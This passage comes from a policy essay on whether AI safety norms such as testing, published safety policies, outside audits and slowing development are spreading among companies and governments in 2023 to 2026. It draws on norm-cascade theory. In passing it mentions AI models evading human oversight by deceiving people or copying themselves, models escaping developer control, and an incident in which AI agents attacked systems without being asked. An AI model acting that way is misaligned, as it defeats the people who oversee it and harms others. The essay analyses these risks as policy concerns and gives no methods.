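The accord has no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding" while praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". "Morally binding" is close to a definition of a norm, which binds people through disapproval rather than through courts. But people can only disapprove of a breach they can see. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, with no duty to tell the public, so a company could ignore their findings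 without any outsider knowing.

The accord leaves out most of what Amodei wanted in his essay. It contains no limit on the rate of progress and no plan for dealing with China. It keeps the outside auditors from his first step, but doesn't give them the employee-like access that would let them watch training from the inside, or the task of reporting incidents. He wanted governments to require other companies to match Anthropic, but the accord has only a remark about what might make sense later. In one respect the companies promised less than they had in 2024, when those that signed at Seoul agreed not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

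| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Testing before release | Yes, with outside experts | Yes, against the company's own limits | Monitoring in training and deployment, with no test required before release |
| Published safety policy | No, only reports on models | Yes | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Some outside testing | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Yes, by an independent auditor |
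| Pacing | No | Stop if risks stay above the limit | No |

All six companies had already made safety promises by signing the Seoul commitments. The accord improves on those promises by adding an outside auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of pledges, are not among the six.

Reactions to the accord depended on what people had hoped for. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg used the same words. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

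The September text had no dates. On December 3 the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

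Companies have also signed softer texts. That same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. It is hard to say what a company would have to do, and by when, to honor them, so they are closer to what Jurkovich calls moral principles than to norms.

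### Which motive fits the order of events?

New evidence of danger explains the change in Amodei's proposals fairly well. In his June essay on policy, he called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for letting the government block unsafe ones, similar to aviation regulation. He did not ask for slower development, and he warned against getting "ahead of ourselves" with stricter measures. By September, after the faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, he wanted the slowdown as well. The change was less sudden than his essay suggests, though, since he had said in January that he favored a slower pace and had signed the employees' statement in July.

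The evidence of danger doesn't explain the timing of the endorsements or who made them. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed incidents by August 6, more than a month before the essay. If such incidents were enough to persuade a chief executive, they should have persuaded Zuckerberg too.

Pressure from staff fits the timing better. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon resigned and three days after a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so their leaders have reason to worry when respected employees call the work reckless. But a proposal as detailed as Amodei's was probably some time in the making, and Coxon's resignation is not one of the two reasons he gave. The resignation may have influenced the timing of the essay more than Amodei's views. If staff pressure worked in September, it was probably because 100 million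 people were watching. Private warnings had achieved little at OpenAI, where executives had brushed aside staff concerns about security months before the incident, according to a *New York Times* report published on the day of the accord.

At least two of the three executives who endorsed Amodei's view on September 12 already held it, although the endorsements look like peer pressure because Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to him by name. Hassabis had spoken in favor of a slower pace in January. Days before the essay, OpenAI published a post in which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to advocate international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop". In an interview with *Fortune* on the Friday, before the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei therefore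 made it less risky for them to state plainly a view they already held, as Kuran's model would predict, because calling for a slowdown makes a chief executive look weak to investors when he does it alone but not when he is agreeing with three rivals. Peer influence is clearest over embedded evaluators, where Anthropic acted and OpenAI promised to do the same.

The companies may also have feared harsher law. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others had set. The immediate threat was small, though. Trump opposed new federal rules, and his June executive order had created only a voluntary review of models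 before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

This motive fits Meta and Nvidia best. Their heads rejected a slowdown in mid-September, then two weeks later signed an accord that didn't include one, when the alternative might have been a statute from the next Congress. The motive explains Amodei's conduct poorly, because he had been asking since June for a law that could block his own products. OpenAI had also published a blueprint for federal regulation that month. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint as building on recent and pending state laws, which suggests that OpenAI would rather help write the rules than have none.

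Lawsuits may have added to the pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Whatever its leaders believe about extinction, a company that can show a court its auditor's reports is probably in a better position than one that can't.

Commercial advantage is harder to test, because a slowdown can serve a company's interests in several ways. If everyone slows down together, the leaders keep their lead and save money. Amodei was open about this, writing that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The pattern of support partly fits this motive. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were ahead, were in favor. Zuckerberg, who was trying to catch up, and Huang, who sells the chips that a faster race requires, were not. Musk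 is an exception, because he was in favor even though his company was also behind. OpenAI's delay of its share sale may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

No single motive explains why all the companies gave their endorsement. The best explanation is that several leaders had become privately convinced that AI was advancing too fast, and that Coxon's resignation and the mood in Congress made September the right time to say so. Meta and Nvidia probably joined only once it had become less risky.

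### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, offered a less generous explanation on the night of September 12. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their talk would prove to be "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for instance by backing rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks and others also argued that slowing down would let China catch up.

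Amodei had anticipated the accusation. He wrote that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when critics called it capture, and he made one unilateral commitment, to admit embedded evaluators. Altman likewise said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Anthropic's June proposal also counts against the simplest version of the charge, because it would require testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That would exempt small start-ups but not rivals close to the frontier.

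The replies are weaker on pacing itself. Amodei answered the point about China by saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them. The same logic applies between companies, which is why he wanted them to act together. It may well be right, but it also means that no company has to slow down until others agree, as Sacks predicted. Sacks's test is fair because it is based on conduct rather than a guess about sincerity. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a wide range of products meant to make its AI more capable and independent.

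Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" without holding the accord to his own test, although it commits nobody to slowing down. His objection was evidently to regulation, and he was content once the companies agreed to supervise themselves.

### Did the companies tip?

The endorsements of September 12 came quickly, and each referred to Amodei's essay, as one would expect in a cascade. But they came from people who mostly agreed already, and Meta and Nvidia did not join them. Since a single frontier company that refuses can defeat the purpose of pacing, these statements among the willing did not yet amount to a norm cascade.

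Outside scrutiny is a better candidate for a norm cascade. Anthropic committed itself first, OpenAI followed almost at once, and seventeen days after the essay all six companies accepted a weaker version, including two whose leaders had just argued that companies could manage safety on their own. But the president had brought them together, and refusing him in front of the press would have been awkward even for an executive who didn't care what his peers thought. We therefore can't tell from the signatures of September 29 how much was peer pressure and how much was pressure from the president. Microsoft, Amazon and the newer start-ups offer a cleaner test, because they have signed nothing that obliges them to hire an auditor. If they hire one anyway, and say they did so because serious companies do, the norm will have begun to spread without the White House.

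## How far have governments adopted the norm?

Governments first jointly acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe in November 2023, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Each summit declaration since 2024 has had more signatures than the one before, but the later ones don't mention catastrophe. A few legislatures have recognized the danger in binding law. The US federal government, which has authority over most frontier companies, has reversed its position more than once.

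### Four summits

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) attributed part of the risk to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Advocates had spent two decades trying to get officials to take this idea seriously. The United States and China both endorsed it, but Russia was absent from the summit.

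The signatories also specified that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make those systems safe, including by testing them, and encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and control dangerous abilities. By Jurkovich's standard, the first statement comes close to a norm of testing, and the second is a weak version of the norm of publishing a safety policy. British ministers told Parliament that before the summit they had encouraged frontier companies to publish such policies, so government encouragement, as well as peer pressure, may have contributed to the companies' first frameworks.

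The next day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the danger more precisely, citing "severe risks" from models that could help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also promised to identify the threshold for severe risk. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

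About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but added no warning about severe harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and neglected national security.

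The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 drew the most support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations as signatories, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that three more countries joined within days. The United States, China, Britain and Russia signed. The declaration's seven action points, given in full in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, are mostly about access, growth and skills. On security, the signatories call for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and favor "industry-led voluntary measures".

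| Text | Signatories | Wording on severe risk | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Russia |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including models that evade oversight | China, Russia |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | None | United States, Britain, Russia |
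| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries and 2 organizations | None | None |

The hosts' priorities explain part of the change. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, whereas France held an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and both wanted investment and a larger share of the technology. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. A text for 91 signatories can also contain only what the least worried of them will accept, and the change of government in Washington removed the most powerful supporter of the earlier wording. The practice of signing declarations about AI spread quickly between 2024 and 2026, but it is poor evidence that governments adopted any of the four candidate norms.

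### The United Nations

The UN gives every country a say, including the many that were not invited to the Bletchley summit. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel reviews research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", a phrase that covers catastrophic risks without mentioning them specifically. Its reports must not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses.

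In February 2026, 117 of the UN's 193 countries voted in the General Assembly to appoint the panel's members, and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. But the panel only gives advice, and no developer has to do anything differently because of it.

The UN's leadership has gone further than its resolutions. In his last address to the General Assembly, in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to put guardrails on AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He was acting as a norm entrepreneur, since he had an excellent platform but could not compel anyone to act.

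### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the strictest binding rules on frontier AI. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

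The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control almost word for word and attributes it to "international approaches". So the declaration had some effect on at least the people who drafted the law.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. In most cases they must also use independent evaluators. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way. The Commission can demand access to a model and, as a last resort, order the company to withdraw it from the market. These powers could delay a release in Europe, but the Act doesn't limit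 how fast a company develops its next model.

In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, which are used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The delay is still evidence of how willing European governments are to burden the industry.

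California, where most American frontier companies have their headquarters, enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The word "catastrophic" disappeared from the summit declarations, but SB 53 gives it a legal meaning. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model escaping its developer's control.

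SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a similar size to identify and reduce risks and to report the results to a ministry. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

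Since 2023, China has required many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment, which the government checks, before their public launch. The official testing standards focus much more on what a chatbot might say, such as calls to overthrow the state, than on whether it could help someone build a weapon. An official framework updated in September 2025 warns that people could lose control of AI, but it is not binding on companies. China therefore has the pre-release testing that the norm calls for, but mostly for a different purpose.

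| Law | Test for dangerous abilities | Publish a safety policy | Outside scrutiny | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Yes | To the regulator; a public summary only where needed | Yes | No, though the Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by methods the company chooses | Yes | No, only disclosure of whether there was any | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, as part of a risk assessment | No | Only reports to a ministry | No |
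| China's rules on generative AI | Mostly for forbidden content | No | Yes, by the government | No |

### The United States changes its mind

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their plans, their security and their safety test results. This scrutiny was compulsory, but it was done by officials rather than independent evaluators. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. One sign that a norm has tipped is that governments keep their rules after an election, and the American government did not keep this one. Trump's order of June 2026 brought back government review before release, but only for companies that volunteer.

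Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest that he did not feel bound by a norm. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, he said in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but proposed none. Two weeks later he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and compared the warnings to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign, both of which he calls hoaxes. Unlike the officials who made excuses for keeping landmines in Korea, he mostly denied that there was anything to explain.

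On September 25, Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. If governments care about their standing among their peers, such isolation should be uncomfortable. Four days later, Trump announced the White House accord with six AI companies. The pressure may have had some effect, or the accord may simply have been an easy way to answer critics, since it created no law.

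In an order the same day, Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If the term comes to mean any chatbot rather than only a system that surpasses people, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound like a proposal to ban AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced such a proposal that month. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence in the older sense, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. This would make an extreme form of pacing compulsory. Congress has not passed the bill. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), Casar said in November that his priority for the next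 Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The narrower bill may find more support, since Amodei also most wanted to slow that process.

Trump sounded a little more cautious by December. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on December 4. "We have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). No new rule resulted, but this was quite different from calling the danger a hoax.

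### Washington and Beijing

During a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, Xi urged Trump to keep AI "under human control", in the words of a Business Times headline (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). The talks ended without a formal agreement on AI, but late that Friday night the White House released a fact sheet announcing two modest steps.

The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what kind of incident would justify a call, or what it would have to tell the other. The White House said that both countries would now call the technology "super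 intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the Chinese one still refers to AI.

On Saturday Trump rejected closer ties with China on AI, saying he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). He also said that the Chinese wanted "to stop our progress", treating their concern about safety as a tactic in the race. He might be right about the motive, since the country that is behind gains most when both slow down. But the same suspicion would apply to any Chinese proposal, however sincere, which makes it very hard to agree on the pace of AI development.

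Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and repeated his phrase about human control. The Chinese account of the meeting included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

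The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite result, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule makes clear who must act and what they must do, so it could become a norm. But it applies to armed forces, and neither government asked its AI developers to test, publish, admit outsiders or slow down.

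Both governments can easily endorse "human control" because the phrase doesn't specify who must do what. A company can sincerely believe that it controls a model until it loses control. The incident channel may prove more useful than the phrase, because governments that are used to communicating can prevent a panic even if they share no standard. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

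### What the public wants

Before a norm reaches its tipping point, governments usually adopt it because people at home demand it, as happened with women's suffrage. Most people in the countries polled want stricter rules on AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In Britain, 89 percent want an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Yet Britain, which hosted the first AI safety summit, still has no law on frontier models.

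Americans' unease about AI rose quickly and then leveled off. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. The rise coincided with the release of ChatGPT. If alarm were cascading through the public, the figure should have kept climbing.

Concern about catastrophe in particular may even have fallen. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that the share worried about losing control of AI dropped from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The drop is large enough to raise doubts about whether the questions and samples were comparable. But it fits the results of a March 2026 experiment with 3,467 British adults by the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. The lab measured how strongly reading about different AI harms motivated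 people to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, human extinction scored 14, the lowest score.

People act on AI when the harm is nearby. Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center near their community, and local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. This pressure gives politicians a reason to look tough on the industry, though towns worried about their water will probably be satisfied with rules that protect it. All of these polls predate the warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether Coxon's resignation or the Hugging Face incident changed many minds.

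### Counting states

The UN has 193 members, so the tipping point would be about 65 under Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third hypothesis. The count below is generous because it includes every EU member as a supporter of whatever the EU signed and treats the Bletchley wording as an endorsement of both testing and publishing.

| Norm | Countries that endorsed it in a declaration | Countries with a binding national law |
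|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | 50 (26%) | 28 (15%): the EU's 27 and South Korea |
| Publish a safety policy | 50 (26%), in weak wording | 0, though some US states require it |
| Admit outside scrutiny | 34 (18%) | 27 (14%): the EU's 27 |
| Slow down when safeguards lag | 0 | 0 |

None of the four norms has the support of a third of countries, even if verbal commitments count. Counting China's content tests as tests for dangerous abilities would add only one country. The 27 EU members adopted their law jointly, so they are not 27 independent cases of a government following its peers. The New Delhi declaration has the backing of 89 countries, well over a third, but it includes none of the four norms.

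The actions of the United States and China, the two critical states, matter more than the number of governments that have adopted a norm. The two countries' positions differ from norm to norm.

- **Testing.** Both endorsed it at Bletchley. Washington now leaves it to volunteers, and Beijing tests mainly for forbidden content.
- **Publishing.** Neither national government requires it. But California's law reaches OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so this norm is stronger in practice than its zero suggests. A single American state can be a critical actor when the industry is concentrated there.
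- **Outside scrutiny.** The White House has asked six companies to accept auditors without obliging them to. China reviews models through its own officials, which is unlikely to reassure anyone abroad.
- **Pacing.** Neither government has accepted it. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

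## Who resists, and can a cascade reverse?

Trump, Zuckerberg and Huang all spoke against a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and the staged model of norms hardly accounts for people like them. In that model, a norm's content is fixed, and the norm either advances or stalls. Opposition comes mostly at the start, and anyone who still resists after the tipping point is a latecomer whom the others will win over. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, object that early researchers treated norms as static things that a state could adopt unchanged. They find this unsurprising because those researchers were trying to show that norms mattered in world politics at all.

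The objection is a little unfair to Finnemore and Sikkink, who wrote that new norms compete with older ones and may never reach a tipping point. But they describe the work of norm entrepreneurs in detail and say very little about the work of their opponents. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, points out that researchers mostly studied norms that had succeeded, which made resistance look futile.

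### How people fight over norms

Wiener (2020), in *Norm(ative) Change in International Relations*, assumes that people always dispute what a norm means because they bring different experience to it. She considers this healthy because a norm gains legitimacy when the people it affects can object to it and help reshape it. She cites the old legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. She also expects people to agree more readily on broad values than on the rules for carrying them out. In climate policy, few object to protecting humankind, but governments fight over emission limits. Similarly, almost everyone wants AI to stay under human control, but people disagree about whether that requires anyone to slow down.

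Some opponents, however, want no new norm at all. Bloomfield calls them "norm antipreneurs" and argues that they have an advantage. They can dismiss the problem as alarmism, and if that fails, they can attack the remedy as untested and costly. Most people prefer existing arrangements until these fail catastrophically, and even then they need a credible alternative.

Formal rules can add to the advantage. The International Whaling Commission changes its catch limits only by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling got that majority by bringing in new members, and the commission grew from 17 countries in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when it suspended commercial whaling. The same rule then protected the suspension. With 89 members split about evenly, Japan's camp would need roughly 89 new allies to lift it. (Bloomfield puts the number at 45, but that would give Japan only two thirds of the votes.)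 In most places, AI companies can release what they like when they like, so advocates of all four candidate norms have to overcome the advantage of the existing arrangement.

Whether opposition weakens a norm also depends on what opponents dispute. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish disputes over a norm's application (whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there) from disputes over its validity (whether anyone should follow it). Disputes over application usually strengthen a norm by making it clearer. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008, France's foreign minister invoked the "responsibility to protect", under which other countries should step in when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. The debate that followed established that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. Disputes over validity can weaken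 a norm, because if enough people come to doubt it, they stop condemning breaches, and breaches spread.

Disputes over the whaling ban were at first about how it applied and later about whether it was valid. Japan initially claimed that its hunts were scientific research, which the ban allowed. During the 1990s, the whaling countries and their allies began to reject the ban. They said that governments had adopted it as a temporary measure, that some species were no longer endangered, and that Western meat-eaters had no right to dictate other people's diets. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two reasons for the change. The first is that campaigners had relied on sanctions and attacks on whaling ships and had refused to compromise, which made whaling a matter of national principle even though it had little economic value left. The second is that no independent body existed to settle arguments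 about what the ban allowed. In 2013 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann still saw no surge in whaling, but Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

Bloomfield thinks this distinction is too neat for new norms. A new norm grows stronger as precedents accumulate, so an opponent who agrees with it in principle but finds a reason each time that it doesn't apply can keep it weak without attacking it. This is a serious qualification here because all four AI norms are new.

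### How norms decay

The political scientist Ryder McKeown added a phase he called "norm regress" to the staged model, using torture as his case. He argued that after September 11, 2001, the Bush administration broke the norm against torture and also presented a humanitarian question as one of national security, much as a norm entrepreneur would. Charli Carpenter responds to his article in *death to norms* (2012), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. She doubts that he showed the norm was dying, because he relied on the American public's apathy and she thinks other governments' reactions mattered more. But she agrees that claiming a norm no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying it. She wonders whether activists make a mistake when they press a government to state its policy openly, because it may then claim a right to do what it had been hiding.

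*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) compared six cases in which challengers succeeded. When the challengers were stronger than the defenders, the result depended on how precise the norm was and how fast its surroundings were changing. Precise norms in changing surroundings died because nobody could reinterpret them to fit, while vague norms in stable surroundings survived with a narrower meaning.

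The conditions around AI change very fast, which threatens the more precise rules about it. A law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will no longer serve its purpose if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Pacing is a vague norm, so it is more likely to be narrowed than abandoned. Huang was already narrowing it when he treated pacing as ordinary product quality, which would let every company comply just by finishing a product before selling it.

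Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think reports of dead norms are mistaken. They re-examined four norms that had supposedly died, including those against torture and mercenaries, and found that people had modified or replaced the norms, or that the norms had become obsolete. They argue that a norm can survive a lot of non-compliance because it belongs to a larger structure of norms that support it. The AI norms do not yet have reliable support of this kind, because most are only a few years old and the older norms closest to them, such as testing a drug before selling it, govern other industries.

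### "AI as normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case against the danger itself in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method is quick, but people then have to build products with it and reorganize work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

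Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They also think organizations would catch a dangerous system early, because it would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paper clips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be given another task. They would rather protect the likely targets of misuse, for example with better email filters and screening of orders for biological materials, than restrict who can have powerful AI, because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

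The Hugging Face incident weakens the argument about trust, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack anything. But it did little damage, as one would expect if ordinary defenses work reasonably well. The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The asteroid comparison can also support more caution, since astronomers responded to the 2 percent estimate by making more observations.

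These two skeptics consider transparency helpful whatever one believes about superintelligence, and they describe tests for deception as a standard part of evaluating powerful models. They object mainly to drastic measures, and pacing could easily become one.

### China and the cost of waiting

Other opponents accept that AI is dangerous but think slowing down would make things worse. In their view, if American companies lost a year and a Chinese company took the lead, the technology would be just as dangerous, and a government that tolerates less outside criticism would control it.

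Amodei's answer was that democracies should slow down only as much as their lead allows. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that careless use of AI mostly harms the country that is careless. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not to build unsafe nuclear power stations. Their argument holds for ordinary accidents but not for an AI system that escapes control, because the harm would not stop at a border. In that case, though, winning the race would not protect the winner either. Altman similarly wrote, in a post that Huamani quotes, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

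Delay also does harm. If AI speeds up the search for medicines, people will die during a one-year slowdown who could have been saved. A slowdown also holds back cyber defenders. Google uses language models to find flaws in open-source software, and attackers can train their own tools while defenders wait. Altman acknowledges that safety measures have "significant costs" but thinks they are justified. Amodei's version of pacing would do less harm because companies would keep training models. Whether the remaining harm is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much an extra year would reduce that likelihood, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

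### Distraction and self-interest

Many critics who study AI's present harms object to talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril writes that neither American officials in 2016 nor the European Commission in 2021 included the collapse of society when they listed the risks of AI. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. He also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one.

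The order of events doesn't show that one caused the other, and the final Act did impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models. But the EU's 2026 postponement gives his complaint some support, because it delayed the high-risk rules, which address the harms he cares about, but not the rules on powerful models. Hoes and Gilardi found that doom headlines don't stop individuals from worrying about present harms. Legislators may still find it easier to postpone one set of rules when they can point to another.

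*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the wider quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI alignment". Ethics researchers say the alignment side draws on a narrow group of well-off, highly educated white men, who are free to worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way. They also complain that companies penalized some of them for raising present harms and later invested heavily in the alignment researchers' concerns. Alignment researchers reply that their critics dismiss the danger with insults instead of arguments, and that fixing only today's problems might be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

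Bristow and colleagues trace much of this to a disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI. But both sides think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and want strong regulation and an assessment of a system's effects. An ethics researcher who finds the extinction statement absurd may therefore still want companies to test their models and let outsiders examine them.

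### The wrong authors

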